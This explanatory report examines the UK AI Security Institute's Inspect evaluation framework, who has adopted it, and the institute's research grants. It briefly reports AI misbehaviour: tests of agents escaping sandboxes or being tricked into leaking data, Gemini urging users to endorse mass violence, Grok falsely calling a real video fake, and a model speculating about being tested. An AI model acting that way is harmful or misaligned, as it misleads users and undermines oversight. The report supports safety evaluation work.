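JJ Allaire, the founder of RStudio (now Posit), whose software many statisticians use, developed Inspect during a sabbatical at the institute, according to Husain (2025) in *Inspect AI, An OSS Python Library For LLM Evals*. By November 2024 he was a staff engineer there and led the project. In *Case Study*, Allaire (2024) described its purpose as collaboration on AI safety testing, particularly within the public sector.

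Allaire has since founded Meridian Labs, which develops Inspect jointly with AISI. An earlier version of the documentation's front page credited only AISI. Among the add-ons, AISI lists several of the sandboxes as its own and Inspect Scout as Meridian's. More than 240 people have contributed to the main code, which is hosted on a British government account on GitHub, a code-sharing site. Inspect is also among the projects on Allaire's account on PyPI, the site from which most people install Python software.

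Maintaining Inspect takes a lot of work. The team put out 11 releases in October 2026, which added support for new models from OpenAI, Google and the Chinese company Moonshot, among other changes. A private copy of Inspect without these updates would be out of date within weeks.

AISI controls Inspect's design, but under this arrangement it would find it hard to make an unpopular change without Meridian's agreement. If many users disliked a new default, they could switch to a fork, and Meridian would be well placed to run one because it has Inspect's creator and several of the companion tools. But the arrangement also gives Inspect a better chance of surviving if a future government cuts AISI's budget.

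### Inspect Evals, the library of ready-made tests

Inspect comes without most of the tests that people want to run. In November 2024 AISI launched a separate collection of tests, Inspect Evals, with the nonprofit Arcadia Impact and the Vector Institute, a Canadian AI research centre. Allaire's *Announcing Inspect Evals* described dozens of tests, on subjects from mathematics to cybersecurity. The collection had more than 70 by the time of *Developing and Maintaining an Open-Source Repository* (2025), a paper on the difficulties of maintaining it, and now has more than 200.

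Most of the evaluations are published benchmarks that researchers elsewhere designed, such as GPQA, which tests scientific knowledge. AISI's *Inspect Evals* also describes a test of whether models will contradict their own beliefs under pressure to lie, and another of whether an attacker can trick an agent into handing over data. The evaluations vary a lot in size. AISI's *Evals*, a catalogue that also includes tests from a Meridian collection, lists one programming benchmark with 26 tasks and another with 225.

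A shared version of a benchmark saves each team from rebuilding it. It also removes some of the differences in the worked example, because two teams that run the same code start with the same prompt and the same scorer. Arcadia Impact's *Inspect Evals* lists checking unusual results during a testing exercise as one use for the collection. For example, if a new model does surprisingly badly on a secret test, the testers can run a familiar public one to see whether something is wrong with their set-up.

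An error in a shared test affects everyone who uses it. Generality Labs, a London nonprofit, now maintains Inspect Evals, the collection AISI helped to create, and decides which corrections go in. It has tightened the rules for changing the collection. Under the policy in *inspect-evals 0.30.0*, only contributors whom the maintainers have approved in advance can submit code. Anyone else who finds a fault can report it and upload the logs that show it.

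### The Engineering Playbook

Inspect does not supply the computers, security and accounts that a serious testing team needs. On 18 June 2026 AISI published its Engineering Playbook, a guide to how its own engineers provide these things. In AISI's *Releasing AISI's Engineering Playbook*, the institute explained that teams rarely document this work and usually have to do it from scratch. The guide has five layers:

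| Layer | What it covers |
|---|---|
| Evaluate | Writing tests that other people can repeat and that allow comparisons between providers |
| Isolate | Choosing a sandbox to match the danger of the work |
| Connect | Managing the traffic between researchers and the companies whose models they test |
| Run | Giving researchers a machine, data, computing power and a way to put their software into use |
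| Scale | Using supercomputers to run the largest open-weight models, which anyone can download |

Connect, whose purpose is perhaps the least obvious, is a single system between researchers and the AI companies. It lets the organisation audit requests and control costs without making researchers wait for permission. If forty researchers each had their own account with every company, nobody could easily see who had sent what to which model, or stop an experiment that was running up a huge bill overnight.

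A researcher can adopt one part of the Playbook without the rest. AISI also offers the five layers as a plan for organisations that want to build "their own AISI". The guide links to the code where AISI has made it public, but some parts come with only a description. A small university group could use the advice on sandboxes, but it would get little from the advice on supercomputers without access to one. The whole plan is most useful to another government or a large testing organisation.

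### The tests that AISI keeps private

AISI gives away the framework but not all of the tests it runs with it. In March 2026, for example, it published SandboxEscapeBench, which tests whether an agent can break out of its container. AISI limited the public version to known types of weakness and kept another set of tests private, citing "security and evaluation integrity reasons".

The security reason is that a good test of a dangerous ability can itself be dangerous. A test built on a little-known weakness would reveal that weakness to attackers. A set of questions about making a chemical weapon, with a marking scheme, would be close to a set of instructions.

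Integrity concerns whether a score is meaningful. Developers train models on large amounts of text from the internet, which may include any test published there. A model that has seen the questions and answers can get a high score from memory. This can happen even if nobody intends to cheat, and it is a risk for every public benchmark in Inspect Evals.

Keeping a test private makes AISI's results harder to check. An outsider can rerun a public test and notice that a scorer is too strict or a message limit too low, but has to take the result of a private test largely on trust. AISI could publish the settings and some sample questions without revealing the whole test, though even these might help a developer prepare for it.

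AISI can also withhold its private tests, which it cannot do with the published framework. A developer that wants to know how its model does on those tests has to let AISI run them.

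## Who uses Inspect, and whether a shared tool becomes a standard

By publishing Inspect, AISI gave up the power to refuse it to anyone. The institute could still gain influence over testing if so many people used the software that working without it became awkward. Inspect would then be a *de facto standard*, a format or practice that most people follow because others do, without a law or a standards body requiring it. Microsoft's Word format was one for years because people needed to open the documents that others sent them.

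AISI's leaders hoped for something like this from the start. At the launch in May 2024, its chair, Ian Hogarth, said that collaboration on safety testing required "a shared, accessible approach to evaluations", according to Government Transformation's *AI Safety Institute releases new AI safety evaluations platform*. *UK AI Safety Institute's Inspect Testing Platform* (Allaire, 2024) went further, saying that openness let the institute influence the standards and practices that others follow.

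Whether Inspect becomes a standard depends on what organisations adopt. An organisation can run its tests in Inspect and publish only a score, or it can also share the results in Inspect's log format so that outsiders can examine and compare them. Accepting AISI's judgement of which results show that a model is safe enough to release would be a much bigger concession. An organisation can use both the software and the log format and still set its own threshold for release.

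### How a shared format gains users

A *network effect* is the benefit each user of a product gets from other people using it. Ten teams that share a test format can run each other's tests without converters. If each team had its own format, they would need up to 90 converters, one for each direction between each pair.

A simple model of a tool's value to a team is *a* + *bn*, where *a* is its value to the team working alone, *n* is the number of partners that use a compatible format, and *b* is the benefit from each partner. To use invented figures, suppose Inspect saves a team 50 days of work a year by itself and two more for each of 20 partners, for a total of 90. A rival that saves 65 days by itself but has only five partners saves 75 in total, so the team stays with Inspect even though the rival saves more by itself.

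This would normally give the supplier some leverage, because the product could get up to 15 days worse before the team left. But Inspect's licence lets anyone publish a fork that reads the same tests and logs, and a team that moved to the fork would keep its 20 partners. If the fork saved 52 days by itself, it would be worth 92 days, and AISI could lose the team over a difference of two days. Network effects can therefore make Inspect's format a standard without giving AISI much leverage over its users, at least while the two versions remain compatible.

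### Independent evaluators

METR, an American nonprofit that tests what AI models can do by themselves, had built its own evaluation tool, Vivaria. METR announced in its document *Vivaria* that it was moving to Inspect, winding down new features for Vivaria and recommending Inspect for new projects. This is strong evidence of adoption, because METR was directing its own users to another organisation's product. A member of its technical staff later told AISI that Inspect was "absolutely central" to METR's evaluations. METR has also built an open-source platform on top of Inspect for running tests in the cloud, and contributes to Inspect's code.

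Apollo Research, a London organisation that tests models for deception, also had its own framework, which had run tens of thousands of test samples. It switched to Inspect after a three-month trial, when AISI was still called the AI Safety Institute. Apollo Research's *Apollo is adopting Inspect* lists the arguments for and against switching. Apollo had found it "quite painful" to rewrite its tests for partners who used other software, and it saw little sense in every group building its own secure sandbox. But by switching it would lose control over design decisions, wait longer for new features and spend perhaps weeks moving old tests, then have new bugs to find.

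AISI's team did a lot to persuade Apollo to use Inspect. Apollo's staff often got good answers to complicated questions within minutes or hours, and the team added many features the morning after they asked. Apollo's staff became confident that the team would maintain the software for at least a few years. They also called Inspect a "Schelling point", a choice that people settle on because each expects the others to choose it too.

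AISI later quoted Apollo as citing "features which would take us months to build ourselves", such as secure sandboxes. In the original, Apollo was describing features it expected Inspect to gain. The difference is small, but it means Apollo was partly counting on future work that AISI could still withhold.

The evidence for both organisations is strong because they explained the change themselves and gave something up to make it. But neither builds frontier models, so their choice of software affects a developer only if it helps them find something the developer then acts on.

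### Other governments' institutes

The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) is AISI's counterpart in the US Department of Commerce. CAISI (2026) used Inspect's built-in agent to evaluate DeepSeek V4 Pro, a Chinese model, on tests that required an agent. Two months later, it used the same agent for its *Assessment of Z.ai’s GLM-5.2* (2026), on another Chinese model. For that assessment, CAISI also ran AISI's published version of a science benchmark and rebuilt ExploitBench in Inspect. ExploitBench gives a model 41 known flaws in the engine that runs web pages' code in Chrome and measures how far the model gets towards a working attack.

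These details are reliable evidence because they come from technical notes in which the American government had no reason to flatter AISI. They also show that AISI's influence extends to CAISI's methods, since CAISI is partly measuring how well a model works with an agent that Inspect's developers designed. If AISI and CAISI both find that a model can't do something, their agreement is slightly weaker evidence than it seems, because a weakness in the shared agent could have caused both results.

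Using the same software has not made results comparable. CAISI warned that its scores on SWE-bench Verified, a programming benchmark, tend to be lower than other evaluators', probably because of different prompts, agents and computing budgets. In the GLM-5.2 assessment, using a prompt recommended by the model's developer changed the mathematics scores by 5–10%.

For reporting results, CAISI has adopted a data standard designed by the EvalEval Coalition, a group of about 400 members, to record evaluation results and the conditions behind them. Founders Pledge's *Our Frontier AI Grantmaking in the First Half of 2026* (2026) explains that the standard was needed because results were scattered across papers, leaderboards and developers' reports with "no common format". Founders Pledge funds the coalition, so it has an interest in the project. Still, two years after Inspect's release, a funder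 that knew the field well did not think Inspect's logs had solved the problem.

CAISI also still decides for itself what to measure. Its September 2025 evaluation of earlier DeepSeek models measured how often they repeated the Chinese Communist Party's claims, and the commerce secretary presented the results as proof that "American AI dominates", according to NIST's *CAISI Evaluation of DeepSeek AI Models Finds Shortcomings and Risks*. AISI can improve a larger ally's tools without having any say over what the ally uses them for.

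Elsewhere, the best evidence comes from joint tests by an international network of government institutes. AISI led the hacking part of the third exercise. *Improving Methodologies for Agentic Evaluations Across Domains* (Seah, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) reports that AISI, the European Union's AI Office and Australia's institute ran two openly available models on 40 hard hacking tasks from the Cybench benchmark and 79 easier ones from Intercode. AISI suggested code to translate the models' messages and tool calls into Inspect's standard terms. The three institutes then agreed on baseline settings, including ten attempts at each task and a limit of 2.5 million tokens, before each changed one setting at a time.

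Outside researchers wrote the Cybench benchmark, and Inspect Evals published a version for Inspect. Michael Schmatz, an AISI engineer, said in a funding proposal by Arcadia Impact that CAISI had based its own version on that one. The British, European and Australian testers then used CAISI's version in the joint exercise. A shared format is supposed to make this kind of exchange easy, and no institute had to bargain with another for the code.

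It is less clear how much these institutes use Inspect in their ordinary work. AISI has said that "other government institutions" have adopted Inspect and its sandboxes, but did not name them. Use in a joint exercise led by AISI is weak evidence of ordinary use, because that is where one would most expect to find AISI's software.

### Frontier developers

Anthropic is the clearest case of a frontier developer depending on Inspect. In October 2025 it released Petri, an open-source tool that looks for worrying behaviour in AI models. One model, the auditor, invents a situation and holds a long conversation with the model under test, and another model then scores the transcript. Anthropic says Petri has been part of its alignment assessment of every Claude model since Claude Sonnet 4.5. Meridian Labs' *Inspect Petri*, the documentation for the current version, states that "Petri is built on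 Inspect AI", and The Decoder reported that this was already true at launch. Anthropic's routine safety assessment therefore runs partly on software that began inside the British government.

Anthropic has also influenced how AISI tests Anthropic's models, because it produced the original design of Petri, a testing tool that AISI uses. Petri comes with more than 170 starting scenarios and 38 scales for judging a model's behaviour. Anthropic disclosed at the launch that AISI had used a version of Petri that was not yet public in its own testing of Claude Sonnet 4.5. AISI later made Petri a major part of its tests of whether models would sabotage AI research, and its staff now help to develop the tool.

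In Anthropic's first published results from Petri, which covered 14 models, its own Claude Sonnet 4.5 had the best overall score for misaligned behaviour, slightly ahead of OpenAI's GPT-5. Anthropic acknowledged that Claude's tendency to speculate about whether it was being tested complicated the comparison. Nothing suggests that Anthropic biased the test, but a competitor might understandably distrust it. Anthropic handed Petri to Meridian Labs in May 2026 so that the industry would regard its results as neutral.

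The evidence that other frontier developers use Inspect is much weaker. Allaire wrote in November 2024 that "frontier labs" were among the contributors to Inspect, without naming any. When AISI described Inspect's users in June 2026, it named METR and Apollo but no frontier developer. A company's engineer might well contribute code so that Inspect connects properly to the company's models, which would help outsiders test the models but wouldn't mean that the company ran its own tests in Inspect. Articles that list several large laboratories as users seldom offer stronger evidence.

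### What the numbers can show

Inspect had more than 50 contributors in November 2024 and more than 240 by June 2026. This is strong growth for a specialised tool, and it suggests that the project could survive losing a few people. But the count gives equal weight to someone who corrected one spelling mistake and an engineer who spent a year on the code, and it probably leaves out most users, since most people who use software never contribute to it.

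Download counts are a worse guide to who uses Inspect. An automated system may download the package many times a day without anyone looking at a result. A large company may download it once and distribute it internally, so the most important users could barely appear in the counts.

Academic papers give firmer evidence because researchers have to describe their methods. *Countering Autonomous Cyber Threats* (2024), for example, published only five months after Inspect's release, reports experiments in which AI agents attacked computers while Inspect managed the settings and displayed the logs. But papers mostly show what academics use, and companies publish much less about their internal tests. A citation also doesn't show whether a finding affected any model.

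The growing number of ready-made tests in Inspect Evals shows only that more are available, and Arcadia Impact's own research suggests caution about their quality. In 2025 Arcadia collected comments from six people at AISI and two at CAISI. Users did not fully trust the tests, so they repeated the checks themselves, which wasted some of the effort that sharing was meant to save.

### Rival tools

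The network's members have no single standard testing tool. In the third joint exercise, Britain led the part on hacking and used Inspect. Singapore's institute led the part on fraud and leaks of sensitive information, and ran the tests in English and eight other languages on its own tool, Moonshot. It had also used its own platform for ten languages in the previous exercise.

This matters because the institute that runs the tests has more authority over them than the other participants. *Who Can Evaluate AI Independently?* (Adan, Wiaterek and colleagues, 2026) examined the roles of all ten members in the network's three published exercises. The lead institutes always ran the models and built the analysis tools. Kenya's institute went from marking answers in Kiswahili to writing new tests about fraud, but Singapore ran those tests and the scoring followed Singapore's framework. The automated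 judges were least reliable in Telugu, Hindi and Kiswahili.

Free software can remove only part of this imbalance. Kenya's institute can download Inspect, but it would still need computers, access to models and enough staff to run a large exercise. Canada, a rich country, didn't run the models either, so a lack of money can't be the whole explanation.

Institutes can also work together without choosing one side's software. When Singapore and South Korea tested how agents leak data during 12 routine office tasks, each side contributed scenarios, agents, tool environments and scoring criteria, according to *An Evaluation of Data Leakage Risks in Tool-Using LLM Agents* (2026). This takes more work than sharing a format. Two partners can manage it, but the case for a common format gets stronger as more partners join.

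Japan's institute may compete more through written guidance. *Understanding the First Wave of AI Safety Institutes* (2024) quotes a description of the institute's role as conducting surveys, examining evaluation methods and creating standards. Those standards could apply to tests run in any software, including Inspect.

Several tools from outside government have ended up connected to Inspect:

| Tool | Who made it | What it is for | How it relates to Inspect |
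|---|---|---|---|
| Moonshot | Singapore | Running tests, especially across languages | A separate alternative |
| Vivaria | METR | Running agents on tasks and studying how to get more out of them | METR is replacing it with Inspect |
| Petri | Anthropic, now Meridian Labs | Searching for worrying behaviour | Built on Inspect |
| Harbor | An outside registry | Collecting tests for agents | An adapter from Meridian runs its tests in Inspect |
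| EvalEval's data standard | EvalEval Coalition | Reporting results | Competes with Inspect's logs, if at all, only as a way to share results |

Inspect has done best as a base for other people's work. This is a strong position, because each tool built on Inspect gives people another reason to keep using it. But many people who use Petri, which is built on Inspect, will think of it as Anthropic's or Meridian's tool and may never consider what AISI wants.

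### The case for an industry standard

Cavanaugh and Camilleri argue that Inspect could become the standard for the AI assurance industry, the companies and nonprofits that check AI systems for developers and customers. They cite projections that the world market could reach as much as $276 billion a year by 2030. If Inspect did become the standard, new firms would not have to pay to build their own tools, and AISI would continue to help shape the field. British firms would also be able to hire people already trained on Inspect and work closely with the team that improves it.

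The strongest part of this argument is that Inspect would save new firms work, since Apollo and METR found it worth switching even though they had already built working frameworks. AISI would also shape the field, mostly in undramatic ways. For example, a graduate who learns to test models in Inspect will probably expect every test to have a full log and every risky agent to run in a sandbox, and may bring those expectations to a job at a developer.

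The advantage for British firms is more doubtful. An American or Indian firm can download Inspect on the same day as a British one and train its staff on the same free documentation. METR, one of the heaviest users, is American. Firms in London might find it easier to meet AISI's engineers, but the team that answered Apollo quickly was trying to help everyone.

Cavanaugh and Camilleri also attach two conditions, that the government support Inspect steadily and that ministers widen AISI's mandate beyond security research. Steady support can't be taken for granted. In 2025 Arcadia Impact asked AISI to pay for the equivalent of three full-time staff to maintain the Inspect Evals collection, and got enough for 1.2. It then asked donors for $50,000, at a time when the collection's users included AISI, CAISI, METR and the American research institute RAND. Marius Hobbhahn, a co-founder of Apollo,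 gave $10,000 from a fund that he could allocate and said that a large funder should be paying much more. This is an example of the free-riding problem, because several well-funded organisations used the collection while its maintainers had to ask for small donations.

Even if Inspect became the standard tool, nobody would have to follow AISI's judgement. Two assurance firms could test a model in Inspect, get identical logs in which it completes 12 of 40 hacking tasks, and still disagree about whether it is safe to release. Nothing in Inspect would show which firm is right. Mitchell (2026), in *Anthropic hands Petri AI test tool to Meridian Labs*, similarly says of Petri that open tools don't settle what behaviour is acceptable.

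A buyer can make a format compulsory, however, and AISI already does so on a small scale. *Autonomous Systems Evaluation Standard* (Black, Arbeid and colleagues) sets the rules for outsiders who want to add a test to AISI's own collection on autonomous systems. They must build the test in Inspect and supply an Inspect log showing that a model or a person can complete at least one sample. AISI can reject their work, which gives it leverage over the people who write tests.

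The government could do the same to assurance firms. Cavanaugh and Camilleri want AISI to help establish requirements for firms that check AI in critical infrastructure, and the UK Accreditation Service to certify firms that meet them. If the requirements included full Inspect logs, firms that wanted the work would supply them. The leverage would come from the contracts, though, and the government could demand any other well-documented format just as easily. Inspect would make the demand easier to meet, which would give firms less reason to resist it.

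*From Disclosure to Self-Referential Opacity* (2026) describes a benefit of Inspect's open release that doesn't depend on controlling anyone. It treats the release as a partial safeguard because the tools would survive changes to the institute. It adds that tools give only limited protection when nobody has the authority to act on the results.

### Whether Inspect has changed a release

There seems to be no public case of a developer delaying, restricting or cancelling a release because of Inspect. AISI mentioned none when it described Inspect's users in 2026, and neither did Anthropic when it launched Petri or when it gave it away. Companies rarely explain such decisions in detail, so a case may have gone unreported, but AISI would have good reason to publicise a clear example.

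Even if a test result did change a decision, the change could be credited to Inspect only if the developer would not have had that result without it. This is especially hard to show for a frontier developer. Anthropic had used automated auditors on Claude 4 before it released Petri, and it could presumably have built Petri on other software with some extra engineering time. Inspect may have helped Petri come out sooner or spread further. That would be a real influence on how Anthropic tests its models, but it would not show that Inspect affects whether Anthropic releases them.

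Outside tests can change a model. FAR.AI, a nonprofit research group, found that Google's Gemini would try to persuade users to endorse mass violence, although it refused to endorse such violence itself when asked directly. According to Founders Pledge, which funds FAR.AI, Google then built its own tests for manipulation and cut Gemini's compliance on those topics by more than 50 percentage points. Google responded to the finding, which FAR.AI could have obtained with any adequate testing software.

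The European Union's AI Office could give Inspect a more direct role in release decisions. The Office ran tests with AISI in the joint hacking exercise, and Founders Pledge expected it to become the first regulator with binding powers over frontier AI on 2 August 2026. If it ever forced a developer to change a model because of a test run in Inspect, British software would have helped produce the evidence, but the European Union would have decided which results called for action and used its own powers to enforce the change.

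## Small grants and the direction of research: the Systemic AI Safety Grants

The Systemic AI Safety Grants fund research that mostly doesn't involve AI developers directly, on subjects such as hospital software, courts and false rumours after terrorist attacks. In May 2024 the government offered up to £8.5 million for this work, and AISI has since made 20 awards of up to £200,000 each. Although any developer can test its models in Inspect, the grants can usually affect a frontier developer only indirectly, when a researcher's work influences a hospital, a regulator or some other body that deals with the developer.

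### How a funder steers research

A funder that wants work on a neglected problem describes it in a call for proposals and offers money. Researchers then decide whether the problem is close enough to their interests to be worth applying. The funder chooses among the applicants and sets conditions on what the winners deliver.

Much of AISI's influence on the direction of research comes from the wording of the call, because people who don't recognise their work in it don't apply. AISI's *Examples of systemic AI safety projects* (2024) uses AI-generated misinformation to distinguish systemic research from research on models. The UK government's *Tech Secretary unveils £8.5 million research funding set to break new grounds* gives a similar example of a project that would curb fake images by changing the platforms that spread them rather than the models that make them.

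Otherwise the call was very broad. The AI Safety Institute's *Systemic AI Safety Grants*, a set of official answers to applicants' questions, put the economy, national infrastructure, education, the media, the law and health within scope, as long as the project dealt with problems that frontier AI might cause in the next two to five years. This steered research only weakly, since a lawyer and a telecoms engineer could both apply without changing their subject much. AISI kept the call broad because it hoped to discover research groups it had overlooked or underestimated, and a narrow call would have attracted the people it already knew.

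Under the grant conditions, grantees own whatever they invent, but they must make every reasonable effort to share what they learn with the public and must release any software under an open-source licence. They must also attend regular meetings and present unfinished work, so AISI hears about results before most other people.

### Twenty seed grants

Michelle Donelan, then the technology secretary, announced the programme at an international AI summit in Seoul on 22 May 2024. Labour won the general election that July and kept the programme, which opened to applicants on 15 October. According to the UK government's *Research programme to ensure UK economy uses AI to grow safely*, the first phase was worth £4 million, and the rest of the £8.5 million would follow in later phases. Project leaders had to be based in Britain, though they could pass up to 30% of a grant to partners abroad.

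Two public funding bodies, the Engineering and Physical Sciences Research Council and Innovate UK, organised the review of more than 300 applications. The AI Security Institute's *20 Systemic Safety Grant Awardees Announced* explains that over 150 outside reviewers reduced these to 82, which went to an expert panel led by Siân John, the chief technology officer of the security company NCC Group. AISI made the final choice of 20, so fewer than 7% of applications succeeded. The panel judged merit and likely impact, but AISI could also consider what it wanted studied.

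Each grant lasted 12 months. At full economic cost, £200,000 might pay for two researchers and a little of a professor's time. The whole first phase cost less than a sixth of the £27 million that UK AISI later reported for the Alignment Project.

### What the grantees studied

The clearest public results come from the Centre for Emerging Technology and Security (CETaS), part of the Alan Turing Institute, Britain's national institute for data science and AI. Its researchers studied how people use AI to spread falsehoods after events such as terrorist attacks. Horton (2026) reported in *UK urged to develop AI crisis response strategy to counter disinformation* that the researchers reviewed earlier research, interviewed 25 experts and ran a simulated security incident. They identified at least 15 major crises since July 2024 in which AI played a part, from the murder of three girls in Southport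 to the attack on Bondi Beach in December 2025.

After the Southport murders, a website called Channel3Now published a false name for the suspect. The researchers found that its owners had set it up with a service that offers AI-generated content to people who want "passive income", according to The Independent's *Experts urge Ofcom to probe AI’s role in fake news*. Somebody may therefore have helped to inflame a riot mainly to sell advertising. The researchers also found that Grok, the chatbot on the social network X, had called a genuine police video of a London protest fake, a claim that got two million views.

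Fifteen cases are enough to show that AI-generated falsehoods are now common in crises, but not how much difference AI made. Rumours spread after attacks long before chatbots existed, and the researchers counted only crises in which AI had a role. Poland Insight's *AI-Driven Information Threats Have Accompanied at Least 15 Major Global Crises*, which covers a talk on the subject at the British Embassy in Warsaw, notes that in elections such tools have so far mostly confused voters rather than changed the outcome.

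CETaS also gave its evidence to the body that reviews Meta's content decisions before the report came out. *Meta Oversight Board* (Stockwell, 2025) described how officials in both Israel and Iran had shared AI-generated images during their conflict in June 2025. It suggested that Meta test fact-checking services inside its apps. The messaging app LINE had one in Taiwan, a chatbot that handled more than 230,000 submissions about possible health falsehoods during the pandemic.

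One grant went to the science centre of the Health and Safety Executive, the regulator that enforces workplace safety law. The centre proposed to study AI in high-hazard environments with a partner, Emlyn Square. If they find that an AI tool is unsafe in a chemical plant, the Executive's own inspectors can act on the finding, so this grant probably offers the most direct route from research to enforcement in the programme.

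Carl Macrae's project at the University of Nottingham was to develop ways of investigating AI incidents and learning from them. Aviation has done this for decades. Investigators publish the causes of a crash, and other airlines change their procedures in response. Hospitals and banks that use AI have no equally established system, so the same failure could happen at many of them before anyone noticed the pattern.

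A few of the awards fit the call less well. Nick Hawes and Ruth Chang, both at Oxford, proposed to apply Chang's philosophical work on hard choices to AI. Chang argues that two options can be "on a par", meaning that neither is better but they are not exactly equal. Someone torn between careers in law and music will usually still be torn if the law firm adds £100 to the salary, although the £100 would settle the choice if the two careers were exactly equal. Their research is about how AI systems should make decisions, and a developer could use it directly. Another Oxford team proposed to evaluate the safety of agents that operate computers. AISI evidently did not apply its distinction between systems and models very strictly, so some of the research is a little more likely to be useful to developers.

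### The second phase that did not follow

AISI intended the seed grants to lead to larger ones. In its first notice of the programme, *Systemic AI Safety Fast Grants*, it said it expected to make about 20 exploratory grants and then invite "more substantial proposals". C2D3's *Systemic AI Safety Grants*, a notice for researchers at Cambridge, repeated this plan. One of AISI's main tests of the first phase's success was whether it identified promising directions for the larger grants.

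The second phase seems never to have opened. AISI announced that the first application window had closed and gave no date for another, and by early December 2026 there was no public sign of a larger award. AISI's *The Alignment Project* tells researchers that the institute expects to run further academic grant programmes, but does not say that any will be about systemic safety. The remaining £4.5 million is also hard to trace. Ministers had offered "up to" £8.5 million, so they may have spent less.

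A researcher considering a move into a new field wants to know whether it will have funding in three years. A 12-month grant with no successor suits people who can add a project to their existing work. AISI had said it wanted to establish a field, but such a grant gives a department much less reason to hire a lecturer in systemic AI safety or train doctoral students in it.

### The Challenge Fund

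AISI opened another scheme, the Challenge Fund, on 5 March 2025. Government Technology's *New Challenge Fund launched for AI security research* put its total at £5 million. Each project could receive £50,000 to £200,000, so the fund would cover between 25 and 100 grants. The subjects included cyber-attacks, misuse of AI and attempts to get round models' safeguards. Applications closed on 1 August 2025, according to Contracts Finder (2025), the government's site for public contracts and some grants.

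The Challenge Fund was probably not the missing second phase of the systemic programme, although its £5 million budget was close to the £4.5 million the programme had left over. Its largest grants were no larger than the seed grants, and it opened before AISI had had time to learn much from the seed projects about what deserved more money.

| | Systemic AI Safety Grants | Challenge Fund |
|---|---|---|
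| Opened for applications | October 2024 | March 2025 |
| Money | £4 million in the first phase, out of up to £8.5 million | £5 million |
| Size of each grant | Up to £200,000 | £50,000 to £200,000 |
| Who could lead a project | Researchers at UK-based organisations, including businesses | Researchers at universities and nonprofits in Britain and abroad |
| Main subject | Institutions and infrastructure that use AI | AI security, including misuse and safeguards |
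| Awards | 20 | No published list |

The Challenge Fund gives AISI closer control over the research. Shortlisted applicants spend four to six weeks revising their proposals with a member of AISI's staff, so AISI can influence even the plans it doesn't end up funding. AISI also normally pays at the end of the project, once it has approved a final report, though it may agree to pay in stages for completed work. It can therefore withhold money until the project ends. But the grantee's employer has to cover salaries in the meantime, which is much easier for Oxford than for a charity with five staff.

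The fund can also influence frontier developers more directly. The AI Security Institute (AISI) told applicants that it might use their research in its tests of real models. If a grantee found a new way to get past a model's safeguards, AISI could try it on the next model a developer submitted, and the developer would learn of any weakness before release. But AISI does not seem to have published a list of awards or any results, so outsiders can't tell whether this has happened.

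The grant process could also be too slow. AISI's timetable allows up to 12 weeks to consider an expression of interest, six to write the full application, 12 to decide on it and four to start work. That makes 34 weeks, nearly eight months, before the research begins, by which time the model that prompted the idea may be out of date.

### How much it costs to change a scientist's subject

Kyle Myers, an economist at Harvard, has studied how far money can move researchers to a new topic, using data from the National Institutes of Health (NIH), the American government's main funder of medical research. Besides funding projects that scientists propose, the NIH requests applications on subjects it wants studied. Myers looked at which scientists responded to these requests in the 2000s. He measured how close each request was to a scientist's existing work by comparing its wording with the abstracts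 of the scientist's earlier papers, according to the American Council on Science and Health.

*Nudging science in new directions* (2020), the American Economic Association's summary of the findings, reports that being in the top 1% for similarity has about 100 times as much effect on the chance of applying as being at the 80th percentile. Larger budgets also attracted more applicants, but the effect was small by comparison.

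The abstract of Myers's working paper, reproduced in Marginal Revolution's *The elasticity of science* (2018), estimated how much money it takes to change a scientist's research direction. Moving a scientist by one standard deviation, which Myers considered a small difference in subject, took four times as much money, or an extra $1 million a year. These figures imply a starting point of about $330,000 a year. The abstract of the published version, *The Elasticity of Science* (Myers, 2020), gives no such figure but still concludes that the costs of switching are large.

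An AISI seed grant was worth about $250,000, a quarter of that extra million, and lasted a year. If it were as hard to get AI researchers to change subjects as it is medical scientists, grants of this size would persuade very few of them to take up an unfamiliar one. Most of the grants would go to people already working on related subjects, as seems to have happened. CETaS had studied AI and election security before it studied AI and terrorist attacks, and Chang had been writing about hard choices for more than twenty years.

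This may still be a good use of the money. AISI may have needed only a small change of direction from the right team, and small changes cost little. Myers also found that the scientists who pursued targeted grants tended to be more productive, possibly by enough to outweigh the extra cost of targeting. AISI received over 300 applications for 20 grants, so it could be selective.

The medical figures probably overstate the cost of moving an AI researcher. A biologist who changes subject may need new equipment, new animals and a year of failed experiments, while a computer scientist can often start on a new problem using the same machines. Social scientists, who lead several of the funded projects, need even less. On the other hand, some AI researchers can easily triple their pay by leaving their universities, unlike most medical researchers in American universities. AISI's grants are too small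 to compete for people whom frontier developers also want to hire. Myers's general finding, that people apply for money to do something close to what they already do, seems more likely to hold for AI research than the $1 million figure.

### Whether the grants added any research

*Additionality* is the research or spending that happened because of a grant and would not have happened otherwise. If a grant pays for work that a university would have done anyway, the university has gained some money and the world has gained no research. With *G* as the money granted and *d* as the share of it that paid for work that would have gone ahead regardless:

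additional research = *G* × (1 − *d*)

AISI asked Challenge Fund applicants for research that "would not otherwise occur", but every applicant has a reason to say their work qualifies, and some may not know whether it does.

The 62 shortlisted teams that AISI turned down for systemic grants would be a better source of evidence. Suppose 20 of them did their projects with other funding (an invented figure). If the winners were similar, about a third of their work would also have gone ahead without AISI, and the £4 million would have bought about £2.7 million of additional research. But the winners were presumably stronger, and stronger teams find it easier to raise money elsewhere, so the amount of additional research would probably be lower.

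A lottery would solve this problem. AISI told applicants that it might use "partial randomisation" to decide which applications reached the expert panel. Chance alone would then separate some of the teams that went forward from some that didn't, and a later difference in their research would be good evidence of what the competition had achieved. When AISI announced the awards, it described its reviewers' work but did not mention a lottery.

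Public money can also affect what companies spend. A company may drop its own research when a university does the same work at public expense, or it may spend more because the university has shown it a promising direction. *Public R&D Investments and Private-Sector Patenting* (Azoulay, Graff Zivin, Li and Sampat, 2019) tested this using quirks in the NIH's rules for ranking applications, which gave some areas of medicine more money than others for reasons largely unrelated to their promise. Comparing these areas separated the effect of the money from the NIH's tendency to fund subjects that were already doing well. An extra $10 million led to a net gain of between two and three patents by drug and biotechnology companies, which suggests that public research mostly added to private research.

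Some of the benefits of research grants are ones the funder did not expect. Azoulay and Li's *Scientific Grant Funding* describes a grant from the US National Science Foundation to Ronald Rivest, then a young assistant professor, for work on "concrete computational complexity". Rivest and two colleagues used it to develop a form of encryption that made secure shopping on the internet possible. An example chosen for its success is little evidence of how often grants succeed, but this one is a reason not to dismiss AISI's projects because no developer has used them within a year or two.

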